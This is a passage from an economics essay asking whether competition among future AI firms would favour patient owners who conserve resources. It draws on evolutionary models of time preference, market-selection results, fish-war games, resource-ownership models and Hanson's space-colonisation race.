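If competition favours long views, they should be more common by now. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson describes slow progress towards them. Predators plan over short stretches of a chase. Farmers learned to plan about a year ahead, keeping grain for the winter and seed for the spring. Today's organisations can manage modest plans for a few years but do badly at much longer ones. He partly blames incentives, because a failed five-year plan can wreck its author's career, while the failure of a fifty-year plan may not be discovered until late in its author's career or after it ends. His proposed remedies include prediction markets, in which people bet on long-term outcomes, and organisations free of close human control that compete on how well they plan. He admits that he is wary of powerful organisations with goals unlike ours.

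Financial returns are stronger evidence that long views are rare. *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* points out that returns have long been well above the economy's growth rate. If returns were 5% and growth were 2%, a church or family that owned a thousandth of the world's wealth and reinvested everything would own about 1.8% of it after a century and a third after two, provided its saving did not push down the return. Buying influence over the distant future this way has been cheap for a very long time, yet hardly anyone has done it.

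Hanson considers three explanations. The first is that genes still govern human culture, so people discount by roughly a factor of two per generation, as Rogers predicted. The second is that people are bad at abstract long-term planning, and that nations, religions and other groups have learned to distrust both grand plans and large reserves that their own members might steal. The third, which Hanson leans towards, is that cultures are still learning. They take a long view in a few areas, such as winning converts and teaching the young, but have found no general method for doing so.

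The first explanation would not apply to AI firms, since they have no genes. The second might still apply, since a growing fortune would remain a target for confiscation. If the third is correct, selection for patience is real but slow. Part of the gap between returns and growth may also be a reward for risk, in which case the gap is weaker evidence of impatience than Hanson suggests.

### Seven centuries of falling interest rates

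There is some evidence that selection has made humans more patient. Stefanski and Trew (2023), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, start from historical data in which the world's real interest rate falls from 11% or 12% in the fourteenth century to 2% or 3% today. In a standard model, the interest rate equals the growth rate of consumption minus the logarithm of the discount factor β, which is higher for more patient people. Growth was near zero until about 1800 and then rose, which alone would have raised interest rates, so β must have risen for rates to fall. Life expectancy cannot explain the early part of the decline, because it did not begin to rise until the nineteenth century.

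Stefanski and Trew propose that patient people had more children and passed their patience on. This requires that people differ in patience, which experiments confirm. Children must also resemble their parents in patience, as studies of families in Denmark and Bangladesh indicate, and patient people must have larger families. The evidence for this last condition is thinner, but in a German survey people who rated themselves as more patient had more children, even after controls for age, income and household status.

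Stefanski and Trew describe the model most fully in an earlier version (2020). It contains 2,000 family lines that differ only in their discount factors and share a fixed amount of land. Parents enjoy having children but also treat them as a form of saving, so patient parents have more of them. With each 25-year generation, the ratio between the sizes of two lines is multiplied by the ratio of their discount factors, just as the ratio between the two savers' money is when the return is fixed. Stefanski and Trew chose the model's settings to match the spread of patience found in modern experiments, then ran it backwards to infer how patience was distributed in 1300.

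In the model, about 90% of people in 1300 belong to the least patient group, which discounts the future at roughly 10% a year or more. By 1600 a more patient group has taken over, and a third group later replaces that one. As patience spreads, the interest rate falls, quickly at first and then more slowly. In English wills from 1585 to 1638, richer men left more surviving children. The model reproduces this relationship closely for bequests up to five times the median, even though its settings were not chosen to fit it. Above that level, it predicts about one child too many.

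Stefanski and Trew conclude that selection explains most of the fall in interest rates, and in the published version, *Selection, patience, and the interest rate* (2024), they call selection alone the key. The 2020 version supports a weaker conclusion. With that version's settings, the model's interest rate falls from about 11% in 1300 to 6.3% in 2000, a level they chose to match returns on shares. The historical series in the same version falls from around 12% to just over 1%, so the model accounts for a little under half of the drop.

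The inferred starting point is even harder to believe. With the same settings, the model has about 40 million people discounting at less than about 5% a year in 2000, but only about 0.002 of a person doing so in 1300. Selection needs at least one patient person to begin with, so new sources of patience, such as mutation, education or religion, must have contributed. The basic model also assumes that children inherit their parents' patience exactly and that technology never changes. The 2023 version adds capital accumulation, rising incomes and longer lives, and Stefanski and Trew report that selection remains important.

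Stefanski and Trew's result also conflicts with Rogers's. He assumed that selection had already brought human time preference to equilibrium, with an interest rate near 2%. If so, something else, such as the risk of default, must explain fourteenth-century rates of 11% or 12%. If Stefanski and Trew are right, it is partly a coincidence that Rogers's prediction matched interest rates at the time he was writing.

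In this model, the most patient line takes thousands of years to dominate. Replacing software every few months instead of every 25 years wouldn't speed up selection among AI firms, because a line's advantage depends on how much it discounts per calendar year. Selection would be faster only if the firms differed more in patience than people do.

### Christiano's argument and Crawford's reply

In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader argument for optimism about the far future. "What natural selection selects for is patience," he wrote. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford 2024) quotes and disputes the passage. Christiano started from the premise that selfishness has no built-in advantage. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals.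 Over a thousand years, he argued, selection would therefore favour whoever cared most about what the world would be like at the end. Patient investors would accumulate wealth, and people who cared about the future might have more children or work for political change that would come after their deaths. Wishes about one's own near future would gradually lose influence. He thought most of people's remaining long-term wishes were fairly altruistic.

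He gave two reasons why history doesn't look like this. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. They follow drives that led to survival in the past, so evolution has had to build in a direct appetite for food, status and offspring. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand more readily than those that value it only as a means to something else. The second reason is value drift. Children copy their parents' values poorly, and a foundation that hires new staff gradually takes on the values of the people available for hire. If machines could choose their successors' values directly, selection could act on the values themselves.

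Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI, replied that this rested on two unstated assumptions. The first was that humans would build agents with stable long-term goals before much more evolution happened, and give them the altruistic values people still had at that point. The second was that those agents would survive against competitors with shorter time horizons and drifting values. Dai suspected that the stable agents humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive. Christiano conceded that values might change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, though he thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem. Dai's worry still applies, because most current AI systems are trained networks whose goals nobody specified exactly, and many language models, as noted earlier, have no stable discount rate to preserve.

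Crawford models Christiano's argument using evolutionary game theory. A group's share of the population rises if the group grows faster than average. The growth rates may reflect births, conversions or, in a later variant, gains in influence. Suppose patient altruists make up 1% of the population and their growth rate is 10% higher than everyone else's. If the advantage lasts, they eventually become the whole population. By Crawford's equation, they reach 5% after about 17 steps (the paper gives 7, which appears to be an error) and half after about 46. Whether a step is a year or a decade depends on how quickly one thinks values spread.

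The outcome changes if some patient people have terrible goals. Crawford adds a group of fanatics, such as religious extremists or ultra-nationalists, who care as much about the distant future as the altruists do. The fanatics start at 0.2% of the population, with a growth rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% after about eight steps, by which time the fanatics make up half the population. By step 20, the altruists are back near 1% and the fanatics make up almost all of the population.

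Crawford considers it implausible either that one fanatical group would keep growing faster than the altruists forever or that the altruists would outgrow every such group. Steady growth matters a great deal. In another run, ten fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. The altruists grow at a constant 1.5 and eventually outnumber them all, even though some fanatical group is growing faster at every moment.

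We can't use these runs to measure how strongly competition favours patience, because Crawford chose the growth rates instead of deriving them from discount rates. They do show that among groups that are all patient, the outcome depends on their other traits. A firm that planned to cover the Earth with solar panels and one that planned to restore its forests could have the same ρ, so selection for patience would not favour the second over the first.

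Crawford also doubts that patient altruists would reliably beat people who care only about the near term. People with short-term goals can still change the distant future, for instance by reshaping institutions for personal gain. The altruists would be more aware of how much could go wrong and less certain which values they would hold after more thought, so they would hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. A careful wetland owner would hesitate for the same reasons and could lose the wetland to a less cautious rival.

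## Traits that compete with patience: appetite for growth and accurate forecasts

Patience helps an owner in economic competition only because it leads the owner to save more. Another owner may save just as much because it always wants more wealth, or may grow rich on modest savings because it forecasts well. If either trait is strong enough, the owners that end up with most of the wealth may not be the most patient.

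### How fast an owner satiates

The earlier worked example gave both savers logarithmic utility, so they satiated at the same rate and differed only in patience. To let satiation vary, economists often write the value of a little extra consumption as

u′(c) = c^(−η),

where η (eta) measures how fast an agent satiates. If η is 1, as in that example, an agent whose consumption has doubled gets half as much from an extra unit. If η is 2, it gets a quarter as much.

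Substituting this into the saving rule, u′(c this year) = β(1+r) × u′(c next year), gives

(c next year / c this year)^η = β(1+r).

Since β is 1/(1+ρ), consumption grows each year at a rate of approximately

g = (r − ρ)/η,

and at exactly this rate if interest compounds continuously. The wealth of an agent that lives off its capital at a constant return grows at the same rate, and the agent spends the remaining r − g of its wealth each year.

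Suppose investments return 10% a year. A patient firm with ρ of zero and η of 2 grows at 5% a year, while a less patient firm with ρ of 2% and η of 1 grows at 8%. The patient firm gives the year 2100 the same weight as today, but it will be far richer by then and will get little from extra spending. It therefore spends half its return now, while the less patient firm spends a fifth. If they start out equally rich, the less patient firm owns 95% of their joint wealth after a century. To keep up, the patient firm would need a ρ of −6%, which means preferring later benefits to earlier ones.

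| Return r | Growth of the patient firm (ρ = 0, η = 2) | Growth of the less patient firm (ρ = 2%, η = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | 1% |
| 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 30% | 15% | 28% |

Below a return of 4%, the patient firm grows faster. Neither firm gets rich quickly at such returns, so satiation matters less. In Ramsey's economy, where growth eventually stops, satiation does not matter at all, because every household holds its capital constant when r equals its own ρ, whatever its η. Full automation might keep returns at 10% or 30%, and patience would then matter much less.

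When agents trade with one another, the interest rate depends on how fast the economy grows. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) shows that survival then depends on a single index that combines patience, accuracy of beliefs and η. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) proves a similar result for a more general economy. If all agents have the same beliefs, Muraviev's index in the simplest case is ρ + ηG, where G is the economy's long-run growth rate, and the agent with the lowest index ends up with all the consumption. If the economy grows at 1% a year, the patient firm's index is 2% and the less patient firm's is 3%, so the patient firm wins. At 3% growth, the indices are 6% and 5%, so the less patient firm wins.

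Financial economists usually call η risk aversion. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, consider that name misleading here, because η would affect survival in the same way if there were no risk. η matters here because it reflects how willing an agent is to let its consumption rise over time.

### An appetite that never fades

In the June 2026 conversation cited earlier, Patel applied this kind of reasoning to AI firms. He argued that even if AI causes no catastrophe, firms that use it will evolve, and selection will favour the ones that grow. The winners would probably save more than others and have an unlimited demand for some resource, such as computing power, though he thought it made no difference which resource it was. His extreme example was a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that copies itself and values each solar system as a means of reaching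 more of them.

Trammell replied that unusual tastes don't by themselves make anyone save more. Someone who insists on a human therapist will save as much as someone happy with an AI therapist if their desire for more capital fades equally fast. But the would-be explorer of the universe mentioned earlier, who always wants more capital, will eventually own most of the wealth. Similarly, a fondness for forests need not slow a firm's growth unless a few forests would satisfy it. Trammell and Patel write in their essay that high savers pull ahead "for whatever reason" they save.

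The third participant, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, doubted that many agents would be like this. He said that people normally turn to status once they have enough pleasures, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up buying things and building libraries. He also argued that if people come to have as much capital as they want, its returns will fall, and the rich will then invest less and consume more. But he accepted that anyone who wanted accumulation for its own sake would behave as Patel described.

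Most people's preferences are a weak guide to what selection will produce, because a few exceptions can come to own a large share of wealth. Suppose owners like the less patient firm above start with a thousandth of all wealth, and owners like the patient firm have the rest. At a return of 10%, the less patient owners would have half after about 230 years. Imas's point about returns is stronger, because the patient firm would pull ahead instead if r fell below 4%.

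A concern for status might slow satiation. In Muraviev's model, agents can compare their consumption to a standard of living that rises with the whole economy. For an agent with η above 1, this comparison lowers the η that matters for survival. If η is 2 and the comparison has half the weight it would have for an agent that cared only about relative consumption, the agent competes as though η were 1.5. An AI firm that cared about its status might therefore keep growing long after it had met its other wants.

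### Patient but wrong

Even an agent that saves a lot can lose its wealth through bad forecasts. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, where agents can trade claims on every possible outcome at every future date. They proved that if the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds, which agents survive depends only on their discount factors and beliefs.

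In their later survey, Blume and Easley give a survival index for the case in which the same kind of random event keeps recurring:

s = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q).

Here p is the true probability of an outcome, q is the probability the agent assigns to it, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The sum is zero if the agent's beliefs are correct, and it grows as they get worse. An agent with a lower index than some rival eventually loses its entire share.

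For example, suppose that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that two firms with logarithmic utility trade claims on the weather. The patient firm has a β of 0.99 but believes that 70% of years are wet. The less patient firm has a β of 0.95 and knows the true odds. Each firm saves the fraction β of its wealth and divides its savings between wet and dry claims in proportion to the odds it believes. A wet year raises the patient firm's wealth by 46% relative to its rival's, and a dry year lowers it by 37%, so one year of each lowers it by 9%. If the firms start with equal wealth, the patient firm has 1% of their joint wealth after fifty wet years and fifty dry ones. Its index is −0.097, compared with −0.051 for the less patient firm.

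If the patient firm had made a smaller error and believed that 64% of years were wet, the error would have almost exactly cancelled its advantage in patience. Against a rival with a β of 0.98, believing that 57% were wet would have been enough to cancel it.

How often firms bet also matters, because a forecasting error loses money on every bet, while discounting depends on how much time passes. A firm that believes a probability is 51% when it is actually 50% loses about 0.02% of its wealth per bet. If it bets once a year, even a tiny advantage in patience would make up for this. If it bet separately on each of 250 trading days, the same error would cost it about 5% a year, which is more than the difference in patience between the firms in the example.

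Fast markets may therefore select strongly for accurate forecasts, but mainly of events that happen often. A firm could predict next week's electricity price very well and be badly wrong about whether a rainforest will recover from logging within three hundred years, and it might lose no money from the second error until it was too late to matter. Selection also doesn't supply knowledge that no competitor has. In Blume and Easley's example, if every trader is wrong, the least wrong one takes over and prices stay wrong.

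The result can also fail if markets are incomplete, as they surely are for events centuries away. Blume and Easley describe how optimists may bid up an asset's price so far that better-informed traders sensibly choose to consume more now and save less, which leaves the optimists with the wealth. Blume and Easley also cite an example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and the market drives out a trader who is patient and forecasts correctly.

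### Learning, luck and new arrivals

Firms rarely know the true odds at the start, so they have to learn them. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner among agents that all try to grow their wealth as fast as possible. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models of the world and shifts probability towards those that fit the evidence. A no-regret learner works without such a list and adjusts its investments to limit its regret, which is how far the logarithm of its wealth falls short of what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have achieved.

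An agent survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. If a Bayesian's list of models is finite and includes the true one, its expected regret stays below a constant. It therefore drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing, even one that learns well by the usual standards of computer science. But if the true model is missing from the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and any no-regret learner eventually drives it out, however close the Bayesian's best model is to the truth. A Bayesian also fails if it gives new evidence slightly too much weight in some periods and slightly too little in others, even when these errors average zero, because its beliefs never settle.

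Small errors in an agent's model reduce its share of wealth slowly. A Bayesian whose best model is off by ε can keep more than half the wealth for on the order of 1/ε² periods when competing against a perfect Bayesian. The comparison also leaves out differences in patience. By Blume and Easley's index, slightly more patience could make up for a firm's slightly worse model.

A more serious problem for firms that might last for centuries is that the world changes. Easley and colleagues show that a Bayesian learner that has become nearly certain of one model can be very slow to abandon it. A firm that had lived through three stable centuries might therefore adjust to a new climate more slowly than a newcomer would. As a remedy, they propose adding a little weight to every model after each update so that the learner never quite rules any out.

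A steady flow of newcomers can remove the reward for accuracy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models agents who die at random and are replaced by new ones with random beliefs. The agents bet on a signal whose true probability equals the average opinion of everyone alive. Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million agents for 300 years, with an average life of 50 years. All had the same income, patience and method of learning, yet wealth became about as unequal as it is in many real countries, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7. The richest had made bold bets and been lucky. The median agent had 39% as much wealth as an agent who had never borrowed or lent, and one at the 99.9th percentile had about 50 times as much.

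Bouchaud and Farmer consider the deaths essential, because agents who lived forever would eventually agree on the truth. If AI firms kept failing and new ones kept replacing them, the richest firms at any moment might just be the luckiest gamblers. The simulation can't show how much patience or skill would have helped, because all the agents were equally patient and skilled.

### A firm that wants wealth for its own sake

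Suppose an AI firm wants only to be as rich as possible and spends nothing on anything else. At a return of 10%, it grows by 10% a year. A very patient rival with ρ of 0.1% and η of 1 grows by 9.9% a year. After a century the first firm is only about 10% richer, and anyone who compared the two firms' accounts would conclude that both cared deeply about the distant future.

Selection does not distinguish between agents that behave the same way for different reasons, because a firm's wealth depends on its actions, not its motives. Blume and Easley compare investment rules to an organism's visible traits, which natural selection acts on directly. In their analysis, a rule that combines the highest saving rate with bets that match the true odds beats every other rule. A patient agent with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs might follow this rule, but so might a program that reinvested everything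 and had no preferences about the future.

The difference would show only when someone offers to buy something irreplaceable. If the patient firm wants a particular lake to exist in the year 2300, it will turn down some offers that exceed the lake's value as an investment, while the accumulator will accept all such offers. The accumulator will keep the lake only while no other asset at the same price is expected to bring more growth, and it cares whether anything lives in the lake only insofar as that affects the price.

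An accumulator may even outlast a firm that serves its owners well. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) model firms with uncertain earnings that go bankrupt when they run out of capital. A firm that maximises the expected discounted payments to its owners builds a reserve up to a certain level and pays out anything above it, because further capital would earn too little. A run of losses is certain to wipe out the reserve eventually and bankrupt the firm. A more patient firm would presumably hold a larger reserve, but as long as it discounts the future at all, it can only postpone the failure.

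Firms that pay out less than they earn can survive forever. Suppose a firm starts with $50 million and earns an average of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If it pays out $5 million a year, the usual formula for this kind of random process gives it about a 71% chance of never failing. If it pays out nothing, the chance is about 92%, but it would have trouble attracting investors.

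Some agents with unlimited appetites do care about the state of the world. In the conversation with Patel, Trammell gives the example of a utilitarian philanthropist who would always have a use for more wealth because it could create more happy beings, perhaps in simulations powered by stars. That plan need not include a living Earth. By contrast, an owner whose main aim is to keep Earth alive satiates quickly, because further wealth does little for that aim once the planet is safe. Its wealth therefore grows slowly when returns are high. It would have reason to keep saving only if it expected to have to defend the planet against richer rivals.

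## Conditions under which competition rewards haste

A patient saver comes to own most of the capital only if it still has its savings when they pay off. In Ramsey's economy it always does, because whoever saves a machine keeps it and collects the return. An owner has less reason to wait if rivals can take what it leaves alone, or if it may not exist when the return arrives. When either risk is large, competition can reward owners who take resources early, and premise 2 of the conservation argument may fail even if some AI firms are very patient.

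### A fishery that nobody owns

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, designed a game that economists still use to study disputes over fishing rights. The fish are a common-pool resource. Let x be the stock at the start of a season, measured so that an unfished sea settles at x = 1. Each player makes a catch, c, and the players together leave R fish in the sea. By the next season the stock is

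x next season = R^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means that the stock recovers faster. A player's satisfaction from a season is ln c, and it discounts the next season by the factor β. No player can store its catch.

Suppose a player considers leaving 1% more fish in the sea. In the standard solution everyone takes a fixed fraction of the stock every season, so there will be about α% more fish next season, α²% more the season after, and so on. The player's own catches rise by the same percentages. Because utility is logarithmic, each extra 1% adds the same satisfaction, and the discounted benefit is proportional to

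γ = αβ + (αβ)² + (αβ)³ + … = αβ/(1 − αβ).

The player stops fishing when this benefit equals the value of the fish it would give up, which happens when its catch is R/γ.

If αβ is 0.9, then γ is 9, and each player's catch equals one-ninth of the stock left after everyone has fished. A sole owner therefore takes 10% of the stock and leaves 90%. Two such players leave 9/11 of it, or 82%, and ten leave 9/19, or 47%. *A Coalitional Great Fish War Model with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Alderborn and Marín-Solano, 2025) gives the general formula, in which M equally patient players leave a fraction γ/(M + γ). Larger groups leave less, even though their players are as patient as the sole owner, because a player that spares a fish counts only the increase in its own later catches and ignores the increase in everyone else's.

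*A great fish war model with asymmetric players* (Breton and Keoula, 2014) extended the game to players with different discount rates, and *Misreporting time preferences in the cooperative management of a common fish pool* (Gråd, 2016) sets out Breton and Keoula's formula for open competition. Suppose that αβ is 0.9 for a patient player and 0.5 for an impatient one, so that γ is 9 for the patient player and 1 for the impatient one. Each player catches 1/γ of what the two leave behind, so the impatient player gets 47% of the stock, the patient one gets 5%, and 47% stays in the sea.

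These fractions apply every season, so small differences build up. The last column of the table gives the level at which the stock settles if α is 10/11. At that value, the patient players have a β of 0.99, like the patient saver in the earlier example, and the impatient player has a β of 0.55.

| Players | Catch per season | Left each season | Long-run stock, relative to an unfished sea |
|---|---|---|---|
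| One patient | 10% | 90% | 35% |
| Two patient | 9% each | 82% | 13% |
| Ten patient | 5% each | 47% | 0.06% |
| One patient, one impatient | 5% and 47% | 47% | 0.06% |

Adding one very impatient player does as much damage here as adding nine patient ones. The patient player's restraint doesn't save the fish either, since the impatient player alone would leave 50% of the stock, slightly more than the two leave together. If influence depends on the size of the catch, the impatient player also has nine times as much influence as the patient one in every season. A β of 0.55 is extreme, but the less patient player still takes more when the difference is smaller. Against a rival with a β of 0.95, the patient player takes 8.8% of the stock and the rival takes 12.4%.

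### Agreements to fish less

Players might do better if they could respond to one another's past actions. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gives conditions under which such strategies lead to efficient fishing. Patience should help, because a threat to overfish in later years deters only a player that cares about those years.

Without such threats, agreements are fragile. Alderborn and Marín-Solano report a 2006 proof by Kwon that when players are equally patient and choose their catches at the same time, no coalition of more than two can last, because some member always gains by leaving to fish freely while the others hold back. Even a coalition of two lasts only if αβ is high enough. A bias towards the present can make larger coalitions stable. Biased players multiply the value of every future season by a further factor. When αβ is 0.9, Alderborn and Marín-Solano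 find that a coalition of three can last if that factor is below about 0.85, and a coalition of five if it is below 0.52, at least on one of their two measures of welfare. But biased players also take more fish than unbiased ones in the same arrangement.

Differences in patience make agreements harder to keep. Bataille and Zou (2024), in *International Fisheries Agreements*, model two countries that divide the benefits of cooperation in fixed proportions. If their discount rates differ, one of them eventually leaves, whatever the proportions. The Atlantic herring fishery partly inspired the model. Norway left an agreement there in 2002, after the stock had recovered and its migration had changed, objecting to quotas set when fish were scarce. Bataille and Zou find that the countries can continue to cooperate if they keep adjusting the division.

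A patient country also bargains over fishing quotas from a weak position, because it has more to lose if talks fail. An impatient country can therefore demand a larger share. Gråd shows that a patient country can gain by pretending to be impatient, though the resulting agreement allows more fishing and leaves a smaller fish stock. If AI firms bargained this way, patient firms might have reason to hide the patience that was supposed to make them good caretakers.

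### When a patient player can bank its catch

The fishing game assumes players eat their catch in the season they take it, but a firm could instead sell the fish and invest the money. Suppose ten equal firms share a fishery, and each fish left in the sea becomes 1.2 fish by next year. A firm that spares one fish can expect to catch about a tenth of those, or 0.12 of a fish. If it sells the fish and earns 5% on the money, next year it has the value of 1.05 fish, which nobody else can take. A sole owner would leave the fish in the sea, because 20% growth is better than a 5% return. But each of the ten firms gains more by catching it, even if its discount rate is zero.

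The patient player in the original game limited its catch because leaving fish in the sea was its only way to provide for later seasons. With a bank account, it can also provide for them by selling fish now and saving the money. Patient firms may then become richer than impatient ones, as they do in Ramsey's economy, while the fishery still collapses.

Economists have studied this problem for oil, which can seep from one firm's land to another's. Sinn (1984) models far-sighted firms that draw on connected oil deposits and can store what they extract in private tanks. Gaudet, Moreaux and Salant, in *Private Storage of Common Property*, find that such storage might remove the inefficiency entirely, presumably because oil in a tank has a single owner who can sell it when it is most valuable. But storage might also make matters worse, because the firms extract the oil too early. The first possibility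 offers little reassurance for living resources such as tuna, because fish in storage can't breed.

*Elephants*, a 1996 paper by Kremer and Morcom, applies similar reasoning to ivory, rhino horn and tiger parts. If buyers expect these goods to become scarce, they will pay more for them now, which encourages poaching and helps bring about the scarcity. Whether a herd survives might depend on what people expect. A speculator who cares about prices in 2060 could therefore add to the risk of extinction in 2030. Kremer and Morcom note that a large enough stockpile, in public or private hands, might rule out extinction. The owner could presumably sell from it whenever poaching became profitable.

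### Private and public ownership of a resource

Secure ownership changes the outcome, but the outcome also depends on who decides how fast to use the resource. *Economic Growth and Property Rights on Natural Resources* (Borissov and Pakhnin, 2016) compares two economies with the same stock of an exhaustible resource, such as oil or diamonds. It assumes that the stock divides into separate parcels, which excludes common pools, and that extraction costs nothing. In both economies the agents have logarithmic utility, cannot borrow against future income, and differ in patience.

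In the first economy, agents can put their savings into machines or into oil still underground. Nobody would hold the oil if machines paid better, so its price has to rise at the interest rate. As in Ramsey's economy, the most patient agents end up owning all the assets. Each period they extract a fraction 1 − β of the remaining oil, where β is their discount factor.

In the second economy, a government owns the oil, shares the income equally and holds a majority vote each period on how much to extract. Each agent prefers to extract a fraction 1 − β of the oil, where β is its own discount factor, so the agent with the median discount factor decides. The most patient agents still come to own all the machines, but this gives them no extra votes.

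Suppose the most patient agents have a β of 0.99 and the median agent has a β of 0.95. Private owners then extract 1% of the remaining oil each year, and 37% of the original stock is left after a century. The voters extract 5% a year, and 0.6% is left. Output also grows faster under private ownership, because more oil remains for later production. If 30% of output goes to machines and 5% to oil, growth is about 0.3 percentage points a year higher. When the most patient agents are a majority, the two economies extract oil at the same rate.

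This supports the conservation argument, since selection among secure owners slows the depletion of a resource. But even the most patient owners sell half the oil within about 70 years and keep the rest only to sell it later. Borissov and Pakhnin add that private ownership makes incomes more unequal, which could lead to unrest or expropriation. In their view, every agent becomes more impatient when the economic order is more likely to break down. If inequality is high enough, public ownership is likely to bring faster growth, though a well-chosen tax on capital income could give private ownership the advantage again.

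### Agents that may not survive to collect

Replacement risk, h, can make even an agent with no pure time preference act impatiently. If the agent has a 50% chance of surviving each year, it gives a benefit t years away a weight of (1/2)^t. An agent that was sure to survive but had a discount factor, β, of 0.5 would give it the same weight. More generally, replacement risk multiplies the discount factor by 1 − h.

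In the fishery with α of 10/11, this agent would take 52% of the stock each season if it shared the sea with a secure rival whose β was 0.99. The rival would take about 5%. An observer could not tell from the catches alone that the first agent valued the distant future as much as the present.

The calculation applies to benefits that the agent must survive to enjoy. An agent that wants a river to exist in 2300 doesn't need to survive until then, but its successor might sell the river. As in the earlier table of successors, the agent has much less reason to hurry if its successor is likely to keep the agent's goals. In the evolutionary models, a risk that strikes everyone equally also needn't change which discount rate selection favours.

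Present AI models don't own forests or oil fields, so this risk mostly concerns future AI firms. If such a firm simply adopted the goals of whichever model ran it, the pace of late 2026 would be alarming. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google DeepMind released on November 18, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had ranked first on the same index three weeks earlier. If a model had an even chance of losing control of a firm every three months, it would have about a 6% chance of keeping control for a year.

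But a new model doesn't destroy its predecessor, and a firm can keep its goals when it changes its software. The release dates therefore measure how fast a technical lead disappears, and the loss of a lead gives developers a stronger reason for haste than it gives the models.

### Waiting and investing in an AI race

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, and alignment means making AI systems act as intended. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

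If that is right, Anthropic had to wait two or three weeks for each day of postponement, probably because rivals kept working and its own smaller-scale research continued. A player that spares fish in a shared sea has a similar problem, because it alone gives up the catch and the benefit depends on what others do. The estimate leaves out any benefit from making Anthropic's own model safer, so the delay may still have been worthwhile. Anthropic did wait, so competition had not made waiting impossible.

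Heavy investment is harder to interpret, because a company that gives up income now for income later may well be patient. By late October 2026, five technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including some leases of up to 30 years. The Next Web reported the $3 trillion figure, from Bloomberg, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The building boom had also left Alphabet and Meta spending more cash than they took in.

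A company may invest heavily because it is patient or because it is afraid of coming second. A company that discounts at 100% a year will spend a dollar today if it expects to get three back next year. It might accept much less if it expects to lose its existing business unless it spends. So we can infer little about a company's discount rate from the size of its investment unless we also know what return it expects and what it thinks would happen if it didn't invest. Spending on something that pays off slowly, and that no rival could take first, would be better evidence of patience.

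### Races to claim an open frontier

Most of the resources a firm might want in space have no owner. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists who send out craft called "seeds" to found colonies at stars or other rich "oases". Each colony uses the resources of its oasis to grow, then launches seeds of its own. Nobody enforces property rights in untouched oases, so the first seed to reach one gets it.

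If some colonists spend an extra century caring for an oasis before they launch, faster colonists will reach the next oases first, and their descendants will reach the ones after that. After enough generations, only colonists who travel at the fastest sustainable pace remain at the leading edge. Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave still have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They would wait a million years for a return that arrived at the frontier. The benefits of a healthy ecosystem mostly stay on its planet, so this patience would do little to protect the ecosystem.

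Hanson argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the leading colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to each oasis they pass through after their seeds have left. If they cared only about the race, the region behind them would resemble a forest after a wildfire, with the easy fuel gone and some large trunks still standing.

A few colonists might stay behind. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than it gains, so they could hold what they had indefinitely. Because the race selects only weakly against leaving a few people behind, the goals of those who stayed could be almost anything. Some might restore what was left of the oasis, though competition would not have selected them for that.

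The Earth differs from these oases because the expansion would start here. Hanson's earlier paper includes two cases in which colonists should launch only after growth at home has slowed. To him, this suggests that colonists shaped by selection would stay in the solar system until economic growth had begun to slow. If so, the prospect of space wouldn't relieve the pressure on the Earth early on, since the Earth's owners would first use up the best nearby opportunities for growth.

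The argument holds only if colonists differ enough in their behaviour, pass their tendencies on, and race for many generations. A strong government could prevent the race by making all colonists behave alike, but only if it acted before they were too far away to control. Hanson gives his assumptions at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### Agents that want to burn resources

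In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that a race like this can cause. In the first, every party wastes resources to keep up with the others, though all of them would prefer a slower race. An arms race is a familiar example. The parties can solve this problem by coordinating if they can make binding commitments.

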